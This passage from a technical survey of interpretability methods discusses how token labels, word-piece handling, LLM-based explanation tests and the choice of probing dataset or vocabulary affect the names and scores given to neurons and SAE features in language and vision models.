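To test whether a unit in a language model detects plural nouns, researchers need to know which tokens belong to plural nouns. Token labels mark where a concept occurs in a text, as concept masks do in an image. Some are easier to make than masks. For example, a program can find every digit in a text without error. But a program cannot identify most concepts from spelling, and a model's tokens often differ from the words that people label.

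### Who marks the tokens

A *treebank* is a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech and each sentence's grammatical structure. The Penn Treebank, the best-known one for English, has separate tags for singular and plural nouns, for example. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, who described it in 1993, timed two ways of tagging. Annotators who worked from scratch took 44 minutes per 1,000 words and disagreed with one another on 7.2% of words. Those who corrected a program's output took 20 minutes and disagreed on 4.1%. At the faster speed, tagging 250,000 words takes about 83 hours, not including the time needed to mark sentence structure.

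A tagger, a program trained on a treebank, labels the same amount of text in minutes. In 2011, Manning put the accuracy of the best English taggers at 97.3% of words, but they tagged only 56% of sentences without a mistake. He traced much of the remaining error to mistakes and inconsistencies in the treebank itself. Accuracy also falls on text unlike the training data. Parsers have a harder task because they must also work out which words are linked by relations such as "subject of". Both tend to make mistakes on ambiguous words, such as "that" or "run". These words are the most useful for testing whether a unit responds to grammar or to spelling, so a 3% error rate can affect the test more than its size suggests.

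Labeling tokens with rules takes only the time needed to write the rules. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, to mark tokens that contain digits or consist of capital letters. For properties like these, the rule defines the concept, so the labels always match it.

A word list is much less reliable for a concept that depends on meaning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give the example of backtracking, when a model abandons one approach for another. Research on how models reason often treats "wait" as a sign of it, but a sentence about a blocked route can express backtracking without that word, and a request to wait by the entrance involves no backtracking. If a word list supplied the labels, a unit that responded only to "wait" would get a perfect score. When Wang and colleagues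 removed the cue words from their test texts, two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5% of the backtracking, while an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text detected 66%.

Documents often come with labels. Gurnee and colleagues labeled European Parliament speeches by language, using the collection's records, and other texts by source, using the part of the training corpus that held them. These labels require no manual annotation, but each covers a whole document. An English speech may contain French names, and Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron for French fires on such names, so scoring against the document's label counts these activations as errors.

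For programming languages, the researchers used a program that recognises code and kept only files it classified with more than 90% confidence. Many tokens in those files are not code. The researchers skipped the first 50 tokens of each file to avoid licence notices, but plain English comments remained, and many of their neurons for code did not fire on them. Their probes did worst on HTML and XML, which can contain a lot of ordinary text.

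Databases can supply facts that no grammar or spelling rule covers. Gurnee and colleagues looked up people in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and searched a text corpus for their names so that they could label surnames "athlete" or "politician". When several people shared a name, they chose the one with the most recorded properties. The surname in a passage about a little-known John Smith would therefore be labeled with the occupation of a better-known one. They do not report how often this happened.

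### Assigning a word's label to its pieces

People and taggers label words, but a token may be only part of a word. A tokenizer can also split the same word differently depending on where it appears. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, "Harvard" is one token when it follows a space and two tokens, "Har" and "vard", when it doesn't.

Take the sentence "The beekeepers inspected hives near Ljubljana." An annotator would tag seven items, including the full stop, and mark "beekeepers" and "hives" as plural nouns. Suppose that a model reads it as twelve tokens:

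The · bee · keep · ers · inspected · h · ives · near · L · jub · ljana · .

A program transfers the tags by comparing character positions and giving each token the tag of the word it overlaps. This fails when a token overlaps two words with different tags. For example, the Penn Treebank divides "don't" into "do" and "n't", but a model's tokenizer may divide it into "don" and "'t", so "don" overlaps both words.

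Even when the boundaries fit, researchers must decide which pieces count. There are at least four options:

- Score only the last piece of each word and discard the others.
- Mark every piece of a plural noun and score all tokens.
- Mark only the last piece and score all tokens, so that "bee" and "keep" become negative examples.
- Give each word one activation, the highest among its pieces.

The table shows the IoU of three invented units with "plural noun" in this sentence.

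| Where the unit fires | Last pieces only | All pieces marked | Last piece marked, all tokens scored | Highest piece per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ers, ives | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| bee, keep, ers, h, ives | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| ers, ives, jub | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first unit loses more than half its score if every piece counts, although it fires exactly once for each plural noun. This penalty is unfair because most current language models read from left to right, so the activation at "bee" cannot depend on the later letters that make the noun plural. Scoring only last pieces avoids this problem, but it also hides the third unit's mistake in the middle of "Ljubljana". Using the highest activation among a word's pieces reveals that mistake without penalising the first two units. However, it gives long words more chances to be active. A unit that fired at random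 on 1% of tokens would fire on about 3% of three-piece words.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, took the first option when they built a part-of-speech dataset from the Penn Treebank. They ran the tagged sentences through a language model, kept the activations at the final token of each word, and looked for the SAE feature that best separated words with a given tag from the rest. They used seven tags:

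| Tag | Words that have it |
|---|---|
| TO | "to" |
| IN | Prepositions and conjunctions such as "because" |
| DT | Determiners such as "the" |
| CC | Conjunctions such as "and" |
| NNS | Plural nouns |
| PRP | Personal pronouns |
| POS | Possessive endings such as "'s" |

These tags differ in how much grammar they test. The treebank gives "to" the same tag in "to Paris" and "to sleep", so a feature that responded only to that word would match the label without reflecting any grammar. A short word list would also cover nearly all determiners and pronouns. Plural nouns test the most grammar of the seven, because there are thousands of them and many words ending in "s" are verbs.

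### How the sparse probing datasets were built

Gurnee and colleagues assembled a much broader collection to find neurons in seven Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, *sparse probing*, trains a classifier that may use at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, the classifier is a threshold on one neuron's activation, so its F1 on test data measures how well that neuron alone matches the label. The researchers use the labels to choose the neuron and the threshold, so they report results on a separate test set.

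| Concepts | Source of labels | Texts | Number of concepts | Activation used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, grammatical relations, word forms | Treebank | 1,438 | 67 | Single tokens |
| Human languages | Records of the European Parliament | 28,084 | 9 | Average over the text |
| Programming languages | Code-recognition program | 5,397 | 9 | Average after the first 50 tokens |
| Origin of the text | Section of the corpus | 8,413 | 9 | Average over the text |
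| Spelling | Regular expressions | 10,000 | 11 | Single tokens |
| Parts of scientific papers | Regular expressions and a simple parser | 4,486 | 14 | Single tokens |
| Compound words | Matching of word pairs | 167,959 | 21 | Last token |
| Facts about people | Wikidata | 26,000 | 17 | Tokens of the surname |

The source of the grammatical labels is uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues name the Penn Treebank in their description, but their list of datasets gives "EWT", the usual abbreviation for the English Web Treebank, a collection of blogs, emails and reviews. The tag names and the size, about 281,000 tokens, fit the web collection better. Anyone comparing a neuron's score with results on newspaper text would need to know which treebank the labels came from.

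Labeling scientific papers required rules about where each feature starts and ends. In LaTeX, the typesetting language used for most mathematical papers, an underscore and a brace open a subscript. Gurnee and colleagues labeled everything inside the braces as part of the subscript but excluded the underscore and opening brace. Under this rule, a neuron's firing on the opening brace would not count as detecting the subscript.

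Gurnee and colleagues also had to choose the negative examples, the tokens without the concept. Suppose a researcher is looking for a neuron that detects politicians. If all the negative examples are names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political, including the names of parties, will look like a politician neuron. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like one, because few random words are names. For verb tense, they took negative examples only from other verbs, so a neuron could not score well just by detecting verbs.

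Labels on single tokens let Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that only partly match a labelled concept. One neuron in the largest model fired on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles that modify nouns. Another fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. The treebank has no tag for either pattern, but its tags show where each differs from the nearest concept. Averaging over the whole text would have lost this detail. An average could not even distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so the researchers used individual tokens to check the neurons they had found from averages.

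### A title detector that also fires on headings

One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for tokens in the titles of papers from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. But titles made up less than half of all the tokens on which it fired. The rest were section headings, which the study's list of concepts did not include.

The high F1 came from the choice of negative examples. Title tokens are rare, so a researcher who wants a manageable dataset takes most or all of them and only a small random sample of everything else. That sample contains few headings. Suppose a corpus has a million tokens, of which 10,000 are in titles and 12,000 in section headings. A neuron fires on 9,600 title tokens, on all the heading tokens and on nothing else. (These counts are invented.) The F1 is

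F1 = 2*B*/(*A* + *C*),

where, as before, *A* counts the active tokens, *C* the title tokens and *B* the active title tokens. If the test set contains all 10,000 title tokens, the score depends on how many of the other 990,000 tokens the researcher adds:

| Random non-title tokens in the test | Expected heading tokens among them | Share of firing explained | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 121 | 99% | 0.97 |
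| 30,000 | 364 | 96% | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 1,212 | 89% | 0.92 |
| 300,000 | 3,636 | 73% | 0.83 |
| 990,000 (all) | 12,000 | 44% | 0.61 |

The second row has one title token for every three other tokens, close to the average of 26% positive examples in the researchers' data on scientific papers. The neuron behaves identically in every row, activating on 96% of title tokens. A separate test set does not help if the researcher samples it the same way.

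Weighting the sampled tokens corrects the estimate. In the second row, each of the 30,000 sampled tokens represents 33 in the corpus, so the 364 heading tokens represent about 12,000. Weighting works only for kinds of token that the sample includes. If the neuron also fired on 20 tokens of a rarer kind, more than half of samples drawn this way would contain none of them.

Researchers can also label only tokens on which the neuron fires. With a random sample of 200 such tokens, they can estimate the share of the neuron's firing that an interpretation explains to within about 7 percentage points. The sample has to include weak activations, because the strongest might all be on titles.

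Negative examples that are too similar to the concept cause a different mistake, making a neuron seem more specific than it is. For compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 texts ending in the pair, 4,000 in which a different word followed "social", and 4,000 in which a different word preceded "security". Many single neurons separated the pair from these alternatives almost perfectly. But on a wider collection of text, the same neurons fired on many different unrelated phrases that were not among the negative examples. A neuron for "social security" should therefore be tested on near misses, to check whether it requires both words, and on ordinary text, to find what else activates it.

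### Language models as labellers

Many explanations of units in language models describe things that no treebank or rule covers, such as "words related to comparison". Oikarinen and colleagues compare six studies of language models, and only the one by Gurnee and colleagues uses existing labelled data. The others have a language model label or write the text.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a test called *simulation* in 2023. GPT-4 writes an explanation of a neuron. A model then uses the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token in a passage, without seeing the real activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the predictions act as token labels that are graded instead of yes or no.

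Word pieces affect this score too, as the beekeeper sentence shows. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 at "ers", 8 at "ives" and 0 elsewhere, and the explanation is "plural nouns". If the simulating model predicts 10 at the last piece of each noun and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0.99. If it predicts 10 at all five pieces of the two nouns and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is only 0.52, although both predictions fit the explanation equally well.

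Simulation requires a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) describes tests that take less compute because they need only a yes or no per passage. In a *detection* test, the model reads the explanation and a passage and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. In a *highlighting* test, which the paper calls "fuzzing", certain tokens in the passage are enclosed in markers, and the model predicts whether the unit would fire on them.

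The two tests can give different results. Suppose an explanation reads "aeroplanes", but the unit fires on the word "runway". Most passages about runways also mention aeroplanes, so the explanation does well in detection. In a highlighting test, "runway" would be marked and the model should reject it. However, the highlighting result depends on which wrong tokens the researcher marks. If they are random words, even an explanation as vague as "nouns to do with travel" lets the model reject most of them. Marking "ship" and "airport" would test "aeroplanes" harder.

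In all these tests, a low score can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the labelling model misapplied it. A high score can also mislead if one model both writes the explanation and applies it. If GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "formal language" but classifies text as formal differently than people do, it may predict the activations well even though the description misleads human readers. Similarly, an image annotator and the network under test can make the same mistakes.

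### How often the explanations fail

Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons, and 1,700 of the explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these, drawn at random, on the sentences described earlier, which GPT-3.5 wrote or sorted. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the sentences that fitted its explanation, and the explanation fitted 50% of the sentences on which the neuron fired. The researchers collected the sentences behind the 50% figure because the neuron fired on them, so random negative examples could not have inflated it as they did for the title neuron.

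Some of the failures would be hard to predict. A neuron explained as "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but on neither of the two tokens that make up "magenta". Another, explained as "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", fired on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist".

All 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, the score's correlation with F1 was −0.1, so it evidently cannot rank the top-scoring explanations. It may still separate good explanations from very bad ones, because a narrow range weakens any correlation.

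Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong explanation can get a perfect simulation score. Bills and colleagues compared the predictions with the real activations on ten passages, the five with the strongest activations and five random ones, a mixture that also distorts the correlation. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows only if a passage contains "2001". If a fraction *p* of passages do, the probability that at least one of the five random passages does is

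1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*,

or about 0.5% if *p* is one in a thousand. A test that deliberately includes sentences with "2001" exposes the mistake at once.

These results depend on GPT-3.5's labels. Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, because a language model processes tokens and not letters, so they used a program instead for explanations about spelling. They also removed wrong and ambiguous sentences before testing, so the low scores are probably not due to labelling errors. Some explanations are ambiguous. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the first and last years, and Huang and colleagues chose to include them.

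Tian and colleagues (2025) had raters judge passages written by GPT-4.1-mini, and the ratings are newer evidence that models can write suitable test texts. But the raters judged whole passages, and a model can recognise the subject of a passage and still mark the wrong words in it. To check token labels, two people can label the same few hundred tokens as the model. If the model disagrees with each person about as often as they disagree with each other, using a human annotator instead would not improve the labels much. The sample needs enough tokens with the concept, because a model that never marked a rare concept would still agree with people on nearly every token.

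### Benchmarks that label whole passages

The main benchmarks for SAEs on language models make little use of token labels. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, includes sparse probing on texts with one label each, such as biographies labelled by profession and reviews labelled by sentiment. Another of its tests uses texts labelled by profession and gender to measure how well an SAE separates two entangled concepts. Chanin and colleagues built their own part-of-speech dataset because SAEBench's sparse probing does not cover parts of speech.

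Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, used a larger collection of 113 labelled tasks, grouped into 60 families of concepts. The number of tasks matches that in a collection Kantamneni and colleagues published in 2025, where each text has one label and researchers usually read the activation at its last token. Deshpande compared two SAEs trained in different ways on the same small model, using classifiers limited to five features. The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The new training method lowered the score by 0.004 on average, although 29 of the 60 families improved. This comparison measures how much information a few features carry about a concept, but not whether they fire on the relevant words.

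Averaging a feature's activations over a passage removes information about where they occurred. In a 100-token biography of a nurse, one feature might have an activation of 20 at the word "nurse" and 0 elsewhere, while another has an activation of 1 at each of 20 words such as "patients", "ward" and "she". Both average 0.2, so no classifier that receives only the averages can distinguish them on this text. Reading only the last token misses the first feature's correct detection of "nurse", because its activation is 0 at that token.

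Passage labels can also hide gaps in what a feature detects. Chanin and colleagues describe a known fault of SAEs in which a general feature fails to fire on particular cases because a more specific feature fires instead. For instance, a feature for American cities might not fire on "Detroit". In a passage that mentions both Boston and Detroit, the feature would still fire on "Boston", so the passage would count as a success. Token labels would show that the feature missed "Detroit".

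SAEBench tests for this fault using the first letters of words, which a program can label exactly. It finds the main features for a letter, then looks for words on which these features fail but a classifier with access to all the model's activations gives the right answer. It is unclear whether the results carry over to concepts such as cities, for which a person would have to label the words.

Tests of written explanations can have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues judged 1,000 explanations per SAE on passages of 128 tokens, four on which the feature was active and four on which it was not. If *r*₊ is the share of active passages that fit the explanation and *r*₋ the share of inactive ones that do not, the explanation's score is

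2*r*₊*r*₋/(*r*₊ + *r*₋).

The "aeroplanes" explanation of a "runway" feature could get a perfect 1 here. Four inactive passages are also too few to judge a single explanation. An explanation that fits every active passage but also one in ten inactive passages still has a 66% chance of a perfect score. If the feature is active in 1% of passages, that explanation fits 10 active and 99 inactive passages in every 1,000, so the feature is active in only 9% of the passages the explanation fits. Averaging over 1,000 explanations makes comparisons between SAEs more reliable, but does not make any single explanation trustworthy.

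One label per passage is sometimes the right choice. The backtracking in the sentence about the blocked route isn't located in any single word, and neither is a text's language or overall tone. Passage labels also suit the SAEs that Wang and colleagues propose, which average the model's activations over a stretch of text before computing features, so their features have no activation at individual tokens. But a name like "plural noun" or "American city" implies that the feature activates on particular words, and a benchmark with only passage labels doesn't test that.

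## How the choice of dataset and vocabulary changes the explanation

The name researchers give a unit can change when they run different images or texts through the network, or when they choose from a different set of words, even though the network stays the same. Sometimes this happens because the unit responds to several things and each dataset contains only some of them. It can also happen because a naming method returns its best match even when every match is poor.

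### One network and two sets of images

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* compares the names that Network Dissection gives to units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 when it uses 19,733 ADE20K images and when it uses 10,103 Pascal images. In the last layer before the classifier, 123 units had an IoU above 0.04 on both datasets. The main text reports that 60 of them received very different names, but the appendix lists 69, so the correct share is probably 56%.

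| Unit | Name from ADE20K | IoU | Name from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 |
| 435 | runway | 0.072 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 172 | car | 0.055 | bus | 0.101 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |

Deciding which names are "very different" takes judgement. The researchers counted "runway" and "airplane" as similar but "car" and "bus" as very different. A more lenient reader would get a lower total, but any reader would count "pool table" and "horse" as very different.

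In the full list, the names from the two datasets do not correspond one to one. Seven units have the name "pool table" on ADE20K but seven different names on Pascal, including "ceiling", "food" and "motorbike". Eleven units have the name "bus" on Pascal but nine different names among them on ADE20K, such as "bookcase", "washer" and "bridge". If each name were an accurate description, units that share a name on one dataset should mostly share one on the other.

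The comparison may understate the problem, because it leaves out units that passed the cut-off on only one dataset.

The researchers also compared concept vectors. A *concept vector* is the list of weights in a trained probe, with one weight per unit in the layer. They trained probes for 32 concepts, such as "chair" and "sky", separately on each dataset and calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors for each concept. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The 32 values have a mean of 0.087, which a table in the paper gives as the average, and a median of 0.078, which the text gives as the average. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the vectors had only a little in common.

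This doesn't prove that the two probes detect different things. If two units always fire together on chairs, one probe might put all its weight on the first unit and the other probe on the second. The probes' vectors would have a similarity of 0, but their predictions would be identical. Each probe worked fairly well on its own dataset, ranking a random image with the concept above a random image without it 92% of the time for ADE20K and 88% for Pascal. Using the ADE20K probes to rank Pascal images would show whether they had learned the same concepts, but the paper does not report this test.

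### How the mix of images decides the name

The researchers suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. The same kind of scene can also look different in the two datasets. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20K's show the whole bedroom.

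The choice of dataset can change the name given to a unit. Suppose a unit fires on half the area of every dog, a quarter of the area of every armchair, and nothing else. Two datasets have 10,000 images each, one with dogs as common as in Pascal and the other with dogs as common as in ADE20K. The armchair counts are invented, and all objects are the same size for simplicity.

| | Images with a dog | Images with an armchair | IoU with "dog" | IoU with "armchair" |
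|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset like Pascal | 1,200 | 300 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Dataset like ADE20K | 50 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The unit would be called a dog detector on one dataset and an armchair detector on the other, although its response to each is the same in both. A unit's IoU with a concept falls when the unit also fires on other things, and on the dataset with few dogs, most of the unit's activity is on armchairs. The share of each concept detected avoids this problem because it is 50% for dogs and 25% for armchairs on both datasets.

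The threshold can change as well, because Network Dissection sets it from the probing dataset. If nothing in the dataset activates the unit strongly, the threshold drops until weak activations make up the top 0.5%, and the method matches a concept to those. A unit therefore has active regions and a best-matching concept on any dataset.

The researchers measured how well each dataset represented the network's usual input by replacing the network's final layer with a new one, trained on the probing images to reproduce the original scene predictions. The new layer matched those predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. It could use everything the network had computed, not only the labelled concepts, so the researchers treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation from each dataset could capture. ADE20K also had nearly twice as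 many images, which may explain part of the difference. For a bird classifier tested on images from its own source, the figure was 89.3%.

### Concepts that are hard to learn

A vocabulary can also contain concepts that the network hardly represents. When a method explains the prediction "bathroom" with the concepts "toilet" and "shower", it implies that the network recognises toilets and showers and uses them to recognise bathrooms. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* tests whether this is plausible by comparing how easy the concepts and the classes are to learn.

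The researchers passed the probing images through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and, for each concept, trained a simple classifier on the network's output. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high if images with the concept rank above images without it. Rare concepts usually get lower scores, so the researchers adjusted the scores as if every concept were as common as the average class.

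| Vocabulary | Median score for concepts | Median score for the classes they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes, CUB bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The researchers then looked at ten scene classes and the five most important concepts in each class's explanation. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

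The comparison favours the scene classes. Every layer of the network that produced the scene scores was trained to recognise those scenes, whereas the concept classifiers could not change the layers below them. Broden also has few images of many concepts, so a low concept score may mean that the classifier had too few examples. Replacing the ImageNet network with one trained on Places365 made no significant difference, so the choice of network probably does not explain the low scores.

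The researchers recommend explaining a class only with concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This rule is better suited to explaining predictions than to naming units. A unit may respond to screen doors whether or not the network needs them to recognise a bathroom. But if a well-trained classifier with access to the whole layer cannot detect screen doors, a unit named "screen door" probably detects something else that often appears near them.

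Long vocabularies are hard for people too. The researchers asked 100 online participants to mark which concepts from a list appeared in a photograph. With eight concepts on the list, participants found 71.7% of those present. With 32, they found 56.8% and took more than twice as long.

### A BERT neuron in four corpora

The choice of text dataset also changes the explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of neuron 221 in BERT changed with the corpus, and they presented it as an example of a general pattern. They ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT from four corpora, which consisted of Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. Annotators then looked for a common theme in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a neuron most strongly or were chosen at random.

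In the BERT study, both annotators found a theme in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets, so the themes were mostly real. But a neuron had 2.5 different themes on average across the four corpora. Random mixtures of neurons had themes about as often as single neurons, in 82% of sets. This result differs from that of the rotation experiment on AlexNet, perhaps because the BERT study judged only the strongest examples.

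Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the changing themes by distinguishing three ways BERT could represent a concept. BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, or a point in a 768-dimensional space, where each neuron corresponds to one direction.

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more sentences with the concept.
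- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus's sentences lie.
- A *local* concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics, for instance, might form a cluster, without becoming steadily more common along any line.

Sentences from the four corpora lie in largely separate regions, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. If a neuron's direction passes a cluster about songs in the Quora region and a cluster about dates in the Wikipedia region, its top examples will be about songs in Quora and dates in Wikipedia, even if the neuron represents neither theme.

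To look for global directions, the researchers sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and checked whether the frequency of a given token rose or fell steadily from group to group. In random data, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron–token pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in each individual corpus, but only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four, so most of these relationships hold only in some corpora.

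Still, 1.9% is more than coincidence would produce. In about 1.6% of pairs, the frequency changed in the same direction in all four corpora. The single-corpus rates imply that this would happen in about 0.06% of pairs if the corpora were unrelated. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, although the tokens involved were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and quotation marks.

The evidence for local clusters is weaker. The researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a neuron's top sentences were as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours in the full space. Neurons with a theme averaged 0.026, compared with 0.010 for neurons without one. The difference was statistically significant, but both values are close to zero. The measure also doesn't distinguish a local cluster from a global concept when the top sentences are close together.

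A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest made up 48% of all top examples, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top examples for 56 neurons. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the problem.

Later studies of other language models give mixed results. Gurnee and colleagues studied compound-word neurons that turned out to fire on unrelated phrases in broader text, which supports the warning about relying on one corpus. Tian and colleagues found that most of the SAE features they tested did fire on newly written passages. But those passages resembled the features' known examples, so the result doesn't show that a feature keeps its meaning in a different kind of text.

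### A bird classifier and pool tables

La Rosa and Gilpin tested a much larger mismatch between training and probing data. They took a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the bird species in CUB and searched for formulas to describe its 2,048 units in three ways. The first used ADE20K's images and human-drawn masks. The other two used CUB's own images, with masks from either Mask2Former, which can label only COCO's categories, or CAT-Seg, which accepts any list of words. For CAT-Seg, they wrote lists of species, colours, shapes and body parts, and added ADE20K's concepts to cover backgrounds such as water.

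| Images and masks | Mean IoU, strongest activations | Concepts appear in the active regions | Right level of detail | Useful for telling birds apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, human masks | 0.052 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| CUB, Mask2Former | 0.029 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| CUB, CAT-Seg with bird vocabulary | 0.077 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The last three columns are average ratings from the user study described earlier, on a scale from 1 to 5.

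When a bird classifier trained on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, was probed with ADE20K, the concepts that best matched the strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. La Rosa and Gilpin call such matches hallucinations and advise against probing a network with a dataset so different from its training data.

The "pool table" label may be more accurate than the word "hallucination" suggests, since its IoU of 0.328 is more than six times the average for this network. Bird classifiers usually start as networks trained on ImageNet, which has a class for pool tables. La Rosa and Gilpin mention pre-training, so this network may once have learned to recognise pool tables and kept some of that ability. If so, the label would describe fairly accurately what makes the unit fire, but would be irrelevant to how the unit helps recognise birds.

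The ratings fit this interpretation. Participants rated the ADE20K explanations 1.51 for usefulness and the bird-vocabulary explanations 4.30, but gave the two sets similar ratings for whether the concepts appeared in the active regions (3.17 and 3.32). A pool table can't help anyone tell a sparrow from a wren, so that explanation would get a low usefulness rating even if the unit fired on every pool table in ADE20K. The gap in usefulness shows that the vocabulary was wrong for the task, but the names may still have been accurate for the images shown.

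The concepts in Mask2Former's vocabulary, by contrast, belonged in the pictures but were too broad, and every explanation included "bird". In the strongest activation range, the explanations covered 67% of the units' active area, but the units were active on only 3% of the area that the explanations covered. Many of these units probably respond to particular colours or body parts. Participants rarely objected to "bird", even when the active regions showed only heads or wings, and rated its level of detail almost as highly as that of the bird vocabulary.

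### When the right word is missing

A naming method can only choose labels from its vocabulary. Unit 1 in the ResNet-18 trained on scenes appears to respond to shop windows, but ADE20K's vocabulary had no label for them. La Rosa and Gilpin found that the search instead labeled the unit "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. This label was close but inexact, since lettering often appears on or near shop windows. An IoU of 0.093 is normal for a unit in this network, so one can't tell from the score that a better label exists.

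They found the gap by comparing two sets of images. One showed where the suspect concept was present and the unit was active. The other showed where the unit was active but the rest of the formula did not apply. If the two sets show different things, the concept probably doesn't describe what the unit responds to. They then added the missing concepts to the list, had CAT-Seg label the images again, and repeated the search. The new formula included the added concepts and had a higher IoU. If people had drawn the masks, annotators would have had to go back through the images and outline every shop window.

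La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the user changes the vocabulary, not the explanation. If someone suggests "umbrella" and the unit does not respond to umbrellas, the search will not select the word. This protects against plainly wrong suggestions, but not against fitting the data too closely. The user proposes a word after looking at the same images used to score it, and can keep proposing words until one works, so the repaired name needs to be tested on new images.

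Different vocabularies can give the same neuron different explanations that don't conflict. For unit 19 of the bird classifier, a list of species, colours and shapes produced a formula about certain species and coloured birds, while a list of body parts produced one about parts of those birds. Both can be true, since the head of a blue bird is part of a blue bird. The formula from all the lists combined had the highest IoU, but the formulas from the separate lists included details that it left out.

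### An artefact or several concepts

Unit 239 might fire on both pool tables and horses, or at least one of the names might be an artefact, the best match in a dataset that contains little of what the unit responds to. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* tries to settle this by scoring each name on the other dataset. The unit's IoU with "horse" was 0.011 on ADE20K, and its IoU with "pool table" was 0.000 on Pascal. Of the 69 units with very different names, only seven had an IoU above 0.04 with both names on the same dataset. The researchers conclude that the disagreement is not explained by units that respond to several concepts.

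That conclusion is too strong, because many units were not tested fairly. For 27 of the 69, the Pascal name was "bus", "airplane", "train", "tvmonitor" or "pottedplant", and all 27 had an IoU of 0.000 with that name on ADE20K. ADE20K's names for the first three are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". Broden merges synonyms, but this comparison evidently kept the two datasets' names separate. The zeros are probably due to missing labels rather than the units failing to respond to these objects.

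A unit that responds to a concept can also fail the test because the concept is rare in the dataset. Dogs appear in 0.5% of ADE20K images. If they filled 5% of each of those images, they would cover 0.025% of all pixels. A unit active on 0.5% of pixels would then have an IoU of at most 0.05 with "dog", even if it fired on every dog pixel. If it fired on half of each dog, the IoU would be at most 0.024, so a unit that responds to dogs and to something more common would fail the test.

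Passing is not conclusive either. One of the seven units matched both "bed" and "curtain" on ADE20K, but beds and curtains are often next to each other, so a coarse activation map could cover both. Another matched "flower" and "food" on Pascal, which is better evidence of two separate responses.

Researchers could better separate the two possibilities by using one vocabulary for both datasets and one fixed activation threshold for each unit, then measuring the share of each concept detected. If unit 239 fires on a large share of the horses and a large share of the pool tables in each dataset, it responds to both concepts. If it fires on pool tables only after the threshold drops for ADE20K, the label "pool table" is an artefact of the lower threshold. Activation levels matter for text too. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten strongest activations in two corpora, the ranges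 overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, even the strongest sentence in one corpus activated the neuron less than the tenth-strongest in the other.

A third possibility is that the unit responds to a single property that neither dataset has a word for. Pool tables and horses might share a colour or a smooth, curved edge. A researcher could test this with new pictures that show the shared property without either object. If the unit fires as strongly on a polished brown sofa as on a horse, any label from a vocabulary of only object names will be misleading, whichever photographs they use.

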